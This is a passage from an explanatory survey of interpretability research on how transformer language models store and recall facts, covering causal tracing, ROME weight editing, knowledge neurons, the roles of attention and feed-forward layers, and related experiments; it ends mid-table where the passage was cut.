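Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a fact enters the computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal vectors.
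2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, from one layer and one token position, and let the model continue.

The effect of a vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

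Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only FFN outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

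They also restored vectors while holding the later FFN outputs for the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept theirs. Doing the same with the attention outputs made no similar difference. So the answer depends on something the middle-layer FFNs do with the subject. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces these results on Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between FFN and attention blocks is largest in layers 3 to 10.

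Meng and colleagues hypothesise that FFNs in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The tracing results fit this account, but they also fit others, because the noise destroys the subject's identity along with everything that depends on it. A restored vector could bring back "Seattle" because it contains "Seattle", or because it contains "Space Needle" and a later layer supplies the city. The middle FFNs might also be assembling the subject's name from its separate tokens.

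### Editing the weights

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to replace facts by changing the weights of a single FFN. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the value vectors, in three steps.

First, it records the activations of all neurons in the layer at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. Call this list of numbers k. Second, it searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris, while hardly changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Third, it changes every value vector so that the layer produces this output when its activations are k:

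new vᵢ = old vᵢ + uᵢ × (wanted output − current output) / (u · k)

In the simplest version, u is the same as k, so each value vector changes in proportion to its neuron's activation. In the original toy network, the activations are (1, 2, 0) and the output is (1, 1). Suppose the output should be (2, 0). The difference is (1, −1), and k · k is 5, so neuron 1's value vector changes from (1, 0) to (1.2, −0.2) and neuron 2's from (0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.1). Neuron 3 is inactive, so its value vector stays the same. The layer now outputs (2, 0), and the probability of "Warsaw" rises from 11.9% to 88%.

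The actual method uses u = C⁻¹k, where C contains the average products of the neurons' activations on Wikipedia text. This makes the change smaller for neurons that are often active on other text, so the edit interferes less with other facts. It is one of the few cases where activation statistics directly determine how researchers change a model.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and questions about similar subjects. An edit works if the model prefers the new, false answer for the edited subject but still prefers the true one for similar subjects. These are the success rates for GPT-2 XL:

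| Method | Edited statement | Other wordings | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing the neurons that attribution selects hardly worked. ROME worked well, but it spreads each change over all the active neurons in a layer, so its success isn't evidence that a few neurons store a fact. ROME's edits do more than make the model repeat a phrase. For example, after an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

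Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to the location that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues take this as confirmation that they know where the model stores its facts, but inserting a new fact in a layer shows only that the layer can hold it. In the toy network, the preference for "London" came entirely from the vector that entered the layer, since the FFN's original output of (1, 1) favoured neither city. Editing the FFN still reversed the answer by overriding that preference.

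### Does tracing predict where editing works?

If editing works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages. They used 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J (six billion parameters, 28 layers) completes correctly.

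For each fact, the researchers measured how much of the probability lost to noise came back when they restored the FFN outputs of five neighbouring layers. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a restoration that brought it to 46.2% would score 0.5. For many facts, restoration had its strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing GPT-J. Some of these peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

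The researchers then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured how close the new answer's probability came to 100%. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. The high scores are also a problem for the storage argument, because if an edit succeeds in almost any layer, its success is weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

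Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the editing task in which success varied more. They erased facts, strengthened them, or trained the model to answer correctly despite noisy inputs, and they used other editing methods, including fine-tuning. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added most in the noisy-input variant, which is the most similar to tracing and has little practical use. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different localisation method.

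Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where a normal run carries the information, while editing shows where an intervention can change it. Hase and colleagues also point out that many earlier studies, including Dai and colleagues', had used interventions to validate claims about where facts are stored.

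Later work mostly agrees. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up study that reached the same conclusion with more models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing effects with average editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, a similar model, so researchers can't assume a close match. In Dream, editing kept working in layers that tracing had ruled out.

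Tracing is also sensitive to the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, uses it to choose layers 8–14 of OLMo2-7B and layers 2–8 of Llama-3.1-8B. *Circuit-Diff* is more cautious and also tries eight different ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts.

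Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a more detailed explanation of the mismatch. They looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can answer a question about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the vector for Merkel's name directly from one chosen layer to the next. The skipped layers received the vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" instead of "English", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

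In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, usually longer and deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works when it changes a step that the computation needs, wherever the fact is stored. Their method treats each layer as a unit, so it doesn't separate the FFN's contribution from the attention block's. It also gives layers inputs they would never normally receive, so the model can use the alternative sets but may not normally do so. Such backup routes would also make ablation misleading, because removing a component that stores a fact might not change the answer if another route takes over.

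### The same neurons for grammar

The attribution method of Dai and colleagues also finds neurons for things other than facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to English grammar, mainly in BERT. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

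One neuron stood out for the plural determiners "these" and "those", and another for the singular "this" and "that". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of a plural determiner and a noun. The singular one appeared in 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither appeared for determiners of the opposite number. Both were in the top layers, like the neurons for facts, and a similarly small number of neurons was involved.

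Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search for the neuron had used only "these" and "those". It also reduced the probability of "scattered", a word that usually comes before plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is also correct. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

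The interventions rarely changed the model's choice. Suppressing the neurons had its largest effect on one set of sentence pairs, where the share of cases in which BERT preferred the grammatical version fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on facts in which editing the knowledge neurons produced the desired answer in only 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A neuron can therefore noticeably change an answer's probability without changing which answer the model chooses.

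They then added two tests of ROME, one for reversed statements and one for synonyms. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but the edited GPT-2 XL still wrote "Italy". After an edit that makes the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it should do the same for "tooth pain", but it still recommended a dentist. ROME changed the edited statement itself in at least 96% of cases in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but it scored much lower on both new tests. When they traced grammar and many individual facts, they also couldn't see the clear division between FFNs at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt.

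This is why Niu and colleagues reject the word "knowledge". Someone who knows that Ottawa is the capital of Canada also knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and can recognise the fact when it is reworded. In their view, FFNs store "token expression patterns", which may be interpretable but don't behave like knowledge.

The argument is stronger against the word "knowledge" than against the claim that FFN weights store facts. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions of a fact need separate edits. A model might store "Canada, capital, Ottawa" and "Ottawa, capital of, Canada" as separate associations, and changing one would then leave the other alone even if both were in FFN weights. The grammar result shows that the method finds a few neurons for any regularity in the model's predictions. Finding some for a fact is therefore poor evidence that they store it, though the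 result doesn't show that they store nothing.

### The last layer of GPT-2 small

Balogh makes the stronger claim that the supposed knowledge neurons in the last FFN of GPT-2 small adjust existing predictions. He had identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons from their activation patterns on Wikipedia text. Of these, seven are active on about 80–90% of tokens, another five promote common words such as "the" and "and", and another ten mostly suppress wrong candidates.

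In his attribution test, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from this group, compared with about 0.18 under random selection. Balogh admits that this baseline is too low, because the group consists of influential neurons and attribution measures influence. The overlap between unrelated prompts is stronger evidence, since a neuron that stored the capital of France would not be expected to rank highly for a question about Jupiter.

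When Balogh set those top 20 neurons to zero, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell noticeably for only one, so the average wasn't due to a few unusual prompts. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the prediction towards function words, and removing them raises the probability of the answer that attention has brought in. A toy neuron with the value vector (−1, −1) would have this effect. It promotes "and" over both cities, so removing it helps whichever city the stream already favours.

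He then checked whether the other 3,040 or so neurons together hold the facts. For 160 factual prompts, he added up their contributions and projected the sum onto the vocabulary. The right token was among the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly phrases with few possible endings, like "300,000 km per second". None of the 15 prompts about capitals succeeded. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd, although the complete model ranked it fifth.

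This test is demanding because an FFN adds its output to a stream that already contains a prediction, so it could help "Paris" outrank its closest competitors even if "Paris" isn't in the top ten for the FFN's output alone. Still, the low ranks make it unlikely that this layer supplies many capitals by itself. Balogh also copied the top neurons' activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another, but this didn't transfer the capital in any of five attempts. He treats this as an illustration, since five attempts are too few to prove much.

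The study covers one layer of one small model with 124 million parameters, and the attribution test used only 20 prompts. Balogh leaves open whether neurons store facts in BERT, the model Dai and colleagues studied, which reads text in both directions. There is some reason to think BERT's neurons differ from those in Balogh's study, since facts of different types shared almost none of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found.

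Balogh goes further and argues that ROME also changes how the model routes information, not the facts it stores. His experiments don't support this, because ROME edits a middle layer, at the subject's last token. Facts could enter the residual stream there and reach the last layer through attention, which would fit both his results and those of Meng and colleagues. He accepts that FFNs in the middle layers promote correct answers, and he found no comparable group of neurons in any other layer of GPT-2 small.

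### Features instead of neurons

Facts may still be stored in the FFNs but spread over many neurons that also serve other purposes, in which case searching for single neurons would fail. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion parameters, using the facts from ParaRel.

Removing the selected features from the residual stream just after the FFN lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as removing the selected neurons. Removing features of the FFN's own activations had about a tenth less effect than removing those of the stream. A language model's predictions of when the stream features would be active correlated with their real activations about four times as strongly as its predictions for neurons did.

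The researchers then varied the share of prompts about five chosen types of fact, from none to all. The features linked to those facts became more active as the share rose. The linked neurons were already active when the share was zero, and their average activation changed little.

Finally, Chen and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and tried to erase them by setting FFN weights to zero. They either removed the whole value vectors of selected neurons or used features to pick out individual weights. These are approximate results:

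| Measure | Guided by features | Guided by neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model no longer gives the private fact | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Nor when the question is reworded | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions still answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The damage to unrelated answers is good evidence that a neuron's value vector serves many purposes. The comparison of influence is less fair, because a feature of the residual stream can carry an answer that attention or an earlier layer put there, without the FFN's help. Removing a feature also requires replacing the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and errors in the reconstruction can lower the probability too.

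The results also seem to conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who found neurons nearly as interpretable as features, and of Arora and colleagues, who could reproduce a model's behaviour with equally few of either. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the studies selected neurons differently and used different tasks. In any case, better features don't show where a fact is stored. A feature describes a pattern in the activations, and changing it shows that the pattern affects the answer, but the weights that produced the pattern could be in this layer or an earlier one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that translating features back into the model's weights is still unsolved, and describe their own method as suboptimal.

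### Networks built to store facts

Another approach is to build an FFN that certainly stores facts, and see what it looks like. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula for one. Every neuron has a random key and a random gate vector, and its activation is the product of their dot products with the input. The value vectors then come directly from a table of facts:

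vᵢ = sum over all facts of (neuron i's activation on the subject × the answer's vector)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 on "Poland" and −1 on "Britain", its value vector in the toy vocabulary is 2 × (2, 0) − 1 × (0, 2) = (4, −2), where (2, 0) is the vector for "Warsaw" and (0, 2) is the vector for "London". When the input is "Poland", each neuron adds a multiple of the "Warsaw" vector and a multiple of the vector for every other answer in the table. Over many neurons, the contributions to "Warsaw" add up and the rest mostly cancel.

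Garcia and colleagues prove how far the right answer stays ahead of its closest competitor. For F facts, m neurons and evenly spread vectors of length d, the lead is at least

1 − c × √(F log F / (m × d))

where c is a constant. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the interference from other facts. The number of parameters needed grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best any method could achieve. This improves on the construction by Nichani and colleagues, which needs extra logarithmic factors. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), explains why the rate matters: several studies with synthetic facts had found that trained language models also reach it. A network with one neuron per fact would fall well short.

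The lead also has to be well above zero for a transformer to use the layer. Attention passes the FFN an imperfect copy of the subject's vector, and a small error could otherwise put a competing answer ahead.

To show that such a layer can control what a model knows, Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to look up books' authors in a frozen FFN. They then swapped in an FFN that stored a partly different table, without further training. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a combined measure of new answers, reworded questions and unchanged facts, while the best existing editing method scored 0.550. The model's perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%. These FFNs came from ordinary training on the fact table, but swapping in one built from a formula also kept the score above 0.98.

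These experiments show that an FFN can store a large table of facts and that a transformer can use it. They also show that there may be no single neuron that stores a given fact, even when the layer certainly does. As in the construction by Nichani and colleagues, no neuron is dedicated to one fact, so a researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would find that many affect "Paris" and that the same ones affect "Warsaw".

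Ordinary models may not store facts in this way. Garcia and colleagues say that their analysis covers constructed FFNs in a one-layer transformer. They also prove that any FFN can be rewritten as a memory of this general kind, but this holds even for an FFN with random weights, as does the key-value formula. A model that stores facts at the best possible rate could also be storing some of them in its attention weights.

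*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* describes earlier work by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues that makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. To make sure that their transformer read the facts from the FFN, they removed the residual connections, so that information couldn't bypass it, and fixed some of the attention weights, so that attention couldn't become a second store of facts. They expect that future work can relax these restrictions. Ordinary language models have neither restriction, so training can put facts in both places.

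## How do attention and feed-forward layers share the work of recalling a fact?

If training can store facts in both attention and feed-forward layers, recalling a fact may require both. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes two rival hypotheses, one that FFNs hold most of a model's knowledge and the other that attention matters more. Under either hypothesis, attention has to take part whenever a name at one position determines the answer at another, because only attention moves information between tokens. The remaining questions are what information it moves and whether it adds any knowledge of its own.

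### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the model completed correctly. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", they describe three steps:

1. At the subject's last token, "Music", the early FFNs add information associated with Beats Music to the residual stream.
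2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last token read the enriched vector at "Music" and extract "Apple".

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tests the order in which information reaches the last token by blocking that token's attention to other parts of the prompt, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35–45%, in earlier layers.

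"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested how information about a subject builds up at the subject's last token. It projected the vector there onto the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's initial token vectors. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early FFNs to zero at this position lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%.

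This shows that early FFNs help build a vector full of words related to the subject, but not that they store the link to the answer, because "Marvel" would suit Captain America just as well. Removing ten FFNs in a row is also a drastic change that may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

To study the extraction step, Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at the last token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for FFN outputs. When the last token couldn't attend to the subject, the rate for attention fell to 30.2%. The heads did more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's vector, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. They also depended on the enrichment, since giving them subject vectors from early layers cut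 the extraction rate by up to half. This account doesn't cover almost a third of the prompts, for which no attention output put the answer first.

### Heads with associations of their own

When an attention head turns a vector about Beats Music into "Apple", the link between the two may come from the FFNs or from the head's own weights. Each head multiplies the vectors it reads by a fixed matrix before adding the result to the stream. Applying this matrix to a token's initial vector and projecting the result onto the vocabulary shows which words the head would promote if it attended to that token.

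Geva and colleagues tested whether attention heads map the embeddings of a subject's tokens directly to the answer. In cases where attention extracted the answer, a head ranked it among its top ten words 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared most often encoded hundreds of them. The test is approximate, because in a normal run heads receive vectors that earlier layers have already changed. But because it involves no FFN, it is fairly direct evidence that attention weights hold some factual associations.

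Yu and Ananiadou found that the division of labour varies with the kind of answer. They divided attention heads into neurons too, and applied their log-probability score to both blocks. These are the sums over all neurons of each kind in Llama-7B:

| Type of answer | Attention | FFN |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Country | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Month | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Capital | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Colour | 4.0 | 4.9 |
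| Number | 2.4 | 6.5 |

The score is biased toward whichever block writes the answer last, so an early FFN that enriches the subject gets almost no credit. When Yu and Ananiadou traced what caused the activations, they found that shallow and middle FFN neurons activate the important attention neurons, which then activate the deep-layer FFN neurons that write the answer. Their chain starts like the three-step account and adds another FFN stage at the end.

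They also set the top 1% of heads for each type of answer to zero. The answer's probability fell by 53% in GPT-2 large and 48% in Llama-7B, but by less than 10% for unrelated types of answer. Languages, capitals and countries shared many heads. A head could be this selective because it stores facts about countries or because it reads countries well out of an enriched vector, and removing it has the same effect in both cases.

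Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, revise the account of the extraction step. They studied Pythia-2.8B on prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", and split each head's contribution to the answer's score by the tokens it came from. For some heads, called "subject heads", the subject contributes at least ten times as much as the relation. These heads promote the subject's attributes regardless of the question. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". "Relation heads" draw mainly on the relation and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject, though the subject seems to matter more in larger models. Other heads do both, and the FFNs also promote many answers of the right type.

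The right answer scores highest because it is the only word that all these contributions raise. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "Rome" and "Italy", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". If these are the only words, "Italy" gets a probability of 79%, though each head alone would leave it tied with another word. A component can thus raise the right answer without identifying it. The relation head, for example, would raise the score of "Italy" just as much if the subject were the Eiffel Tower.

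### Does the account hold for other models?

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated several of these tests on 17 models. In causal tracing, early FFNs at the subject's last token had the clearest effect in most GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect too.

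Choe and colleagues got a different result in the next test, where they kept either the attention layer or the FFN layer with the most concentrated effects corrupted and restored the rest. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the tracing effect by 84% for the FFN layer but only 8% for the attention layer. They suspected that information was flowing around the blocked attention layer, so they zeroed five consecutive layers. Blocking early attention then did substantial damage in Qwen as well, and they concluded that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention.

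That conclusion goes further than the results support. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the final test, a DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results, and the tracing results for the whole Qwen family show both blocks contributing. Early attention also combines the tokens of a name, which requires no stored facts. At "Music", the network has no information that the subject is Beats Music until attention brings in "Beats", so blocking early attention would harm recall even if every fact were in the FFNs. Choe and colleagues themselves list the way models split names into tokens as a possible cause of the difference.

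*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results from LLaDA-8B that fit this reading. Restoring only the early FFN outputs scored 0.917, close to the 0.967 for restoring the FFN outputs of all layers. Almost all of attention's effect came from the first layer. Restoring that layer's attention together with the next eight FFNs scored 0.943, about the same as the 0.936 for restoring both attention and FFNs in all the early layers.

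Other recent studies differ on which kind of layer matters more. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removes blocks from pretrained models and finds that FFNs affect factual words more strongly and more selectively than attention does. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorisation early in training largely to attention heads in the lower layers. In small models, removing one head eliminated it, but the same search failed in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

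The transformer architecture doesn't determine whether attention or feed-forward layers select the fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how to build a network in which attention only averages the subject and relation tokens, and a feed-forward layer then selects the right fact. It also shows how to build one that selects the fact with one attention head per relation and no feed-forward layer.

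### Training with one block frozen

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with some weights frozen at their random starting values. One version freezes the FFNs. Another freezes the query and key weights, which determine where each head attends. Attention still responds to the text, because the frozen weights are applied to vectors that depend on it. A third version, MixiT, replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random matrix, so each position always mixes in the same earlier positions in the same proportions.

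| Task | All trained | FFNs frozen | Queries and keys frozen | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Several lookups in a row | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.6% | – | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Memorising random pairs | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
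| Log perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |

Models can still do arithmetic and sentiment classification with fixed random attention. They can't find information in the prompt this way, because the right place to look changes with every prompt, but that task doesn't need trained feed-forward layers.

Memorisation shows the opposite pattern. The network had to learn 262,144 random pairs, each with one of 512 possible values, which is 9 bits per pair and 2.36 million bits in total. Freezing the FFNs leaves only half the parameters trainable, so some drop in memorisation is unavoidable. But the network also stored only 1.13 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 2.25 when only the queries and keys were frozen. Dong and colleagues conclude that FFNs do most of the memorising.

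Attention also contributes. The query and key weights are only about 8% of the parameters, but freezing them lowered accuracy by 31 points. The fully trained network stored 2.98 bits per parameter and had learned every pair, so its capacity may be higher.

Random pairs are a simplified stand-in for facts. In a question about Beats Music, the name can appear anywhere in the sentence and the model has to find it, which may be one reason why fixed attention does so much worse on ordinary text. These networks also had fewer than a million parameters. The experiment shows that FFNs are good at memorising when a task requires nothing else, but it doesn't show that large models keep their facts there.

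### FFNs that see only one token

*MemoryLLM* separates the blocks in a different way. Its FFNs never read the residual stream. In every layer, they receive only the token's initial vector, x₀:

x_next = x + attention(x) + FFN(x₀)

Each token therefore gets the same FFN output in every text, so developers can compute these outputs once and store them in a table. The FFN at "Music" has no access to "Beats", so the model has to assemble what it knows about the company through attention. The activations on "Warsaw" are also the same whether the model recalls the word or copies it, so in this design they can't be used to distinguish recall from copying.

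To find out what the FFNs contribute, the researchers multiplied their outputs by a factor between 1 and 0.5 in a model with a billion parameters. They grouped the test tasks into those that depend on recall and those that depend on reasoning:

| Task | Group | Factor 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (perplexity) | Recall | 24.3 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 53.7 | +121% |
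| LAMBADA | Recall | 36.1% | 35.5% | 20.0% | 10.9% | −70% |
| SiQA | Recall | 78.3% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 53.8% | −31% |
| ARC-Easy | Recall | 51.6% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 31.7% | −39% |
| HellaSwag | Reasoning | 37.2% | 37.5% | 36.1% | 33.0% | −11% |
| Winogrande | Reasoning | 52.3% | 51.8% | 49.0% | 50.1% | −4% |
| BoolQ | Reasoning | 62.1% | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.3% | −1% |
| PIQA | Reasoning | 70.2% | 70.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% | −3% |

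Performance fell more on every recall task than on any reasoning task. This contrast is less impressive because the model could barely do two of the reasoning tasks to begin with, so its scores on them had little room to fall. Winogrande offers two options, so the model's 52.3% is close to guessing. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and always answering "yes" would score about 62%.

Measuring scores relative to guessing is fairer to the other tasks. The margin above guessing then falls by about 75% on ARC-Easy, 35% on HellaSwag and 11% on PIQA, so the difference between the groups shrinks but remains. The grouping is also debatable, because LAMBADA requires the model to supply the last word of a passage after reading the rest, which tests the use of context at least as much as stored knowledge.

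With 737 million parameters, MemoryLLM had a perplexity of 30.0 on WikiText-2, worse than the 25.5 of an ordinary transformer of the same size. Returning part of the FFN parameters to the residual stream closed most of the gap, so ordinary FFNs evidently use context in a helpful way that a table indexed by single tokens can't.

### Removing and enlarging FFNs at different depths

Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained models from scratch with larger FFNs in some layers and none in the rest, keeping the total number of parameters the same. They put the larger FFNs in 10% to 90% of the layers, at the beginning, middle or end of the model. The models ranged from 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

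Concentrating the FFNs in 10–30% of the layers usually made models worse. Spreading them over the middle 70% beat the standard design at every model size, with average relative gains of 1.3% to 3.8%. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on zsRE, a set of factual questions, rose by a relative 3.1%. In a 24-layer model, putting the FFNs in the middle 70% of layers raised zsRE accuracy by 3.8%, while putting them in the first 70% lowered it by 0.5%.

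These gains are small, and the 40-layer models didn't follow the pattern closely. At 570 million parameters, the best average came from putting FFNs in only the first 90% of layers. Still, a model can go without FFNs in 30% of its layers and keep its factual knowledge, provided that the remaining FFNs are larger. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that FFNs in the first and last few layers may be redundant.

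This is compatible with Geva and colleagues' finding that removing early FFNs does damage. In a trained model, later layers have learned to rely on what the early FFNs add, whereas a model trained without them can learn to do the same work elsewhere. Ablation shows where a particular model does something, but other models may do it in other layers.

### FFN outputs that help and outputs that hinder

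Most of these experiments remove an FFN's output or weaken it. Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, also strengthened it, one layer at a time:

x_next = x_mid + α × FFN(x_mid)

The factor α ranged from 0, which removes the output, to 2, which doubles it, and α = 1 is the normal model. In each task, the model had to find information hidden in a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. The question shares words with the hidden passage in the literal version but hardly any in the semantic version, where the model has to connect the two by meaning. Yang measured the margin, M, which is the score of the right answer's token minus the highest score of any other token.

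Removing an "amplifier" layer lowers the margin, and doubling its strength raises it. "Suppressor" layers have the opposite effects. In a third group, which Yang calls calibrated, both changes lower the margin, so the normal strength is about right. The remaining layers have weak or mixed effects.

Across four models and two tasks, the last FFN was a suppressor in seven of eight cases, meaning that the model favoured the correct answer more strongly without it. This fits earlier findings that the dominant neurons in GPT-2's last layers lower the leading token's score, and that neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small push predictions towards function words. The last FFN could still be useful, because a layer that tempers overconfident predictions would also reduce the margin on questions the model gets right. The survey by Jia and colleagues cites a 2024 study that found such a mechanism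 in the final layer.

Of the 100 layers in the four models, 60 had a different role in the literal task than in the semantic one, though this count includes layers that only moved into or out of the weak group. In a stricter test that reduced each FFN's output to a quarter, 20 layers clearly helped in one task and hindered in the other. For example, weakening layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B hurt literal search and improved semantic search.

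Yang predicts whether a layer helps from the direction of its output. Let ∇M be the gradient of the margin with respect to the residual stream just after the FFN, in other words the direction in which a small push would raise the margin fastest. The prediction is

s = FFN(x_mid) · ∇M

margin lost by scaling the output by α ≈ (1 − α) × s

If s is positive, the output pushes towards the right answer, so weakening it should hurt the prediction, whereas weakening an output with negative s should help.

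The toy network shows why size is a poor substitute for direction. With "Warsaw" as the right answer and "London" as its closest competitor, the margin's gradient is (2, −2). The table gives the normal FFN output and the outputs after removing neuron 2 or doubling its activation:

| Neuron 2's activation | FFN output | Length of output | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 (normal) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 |
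| 4 | (1, 2) | 2.24 | −2 |

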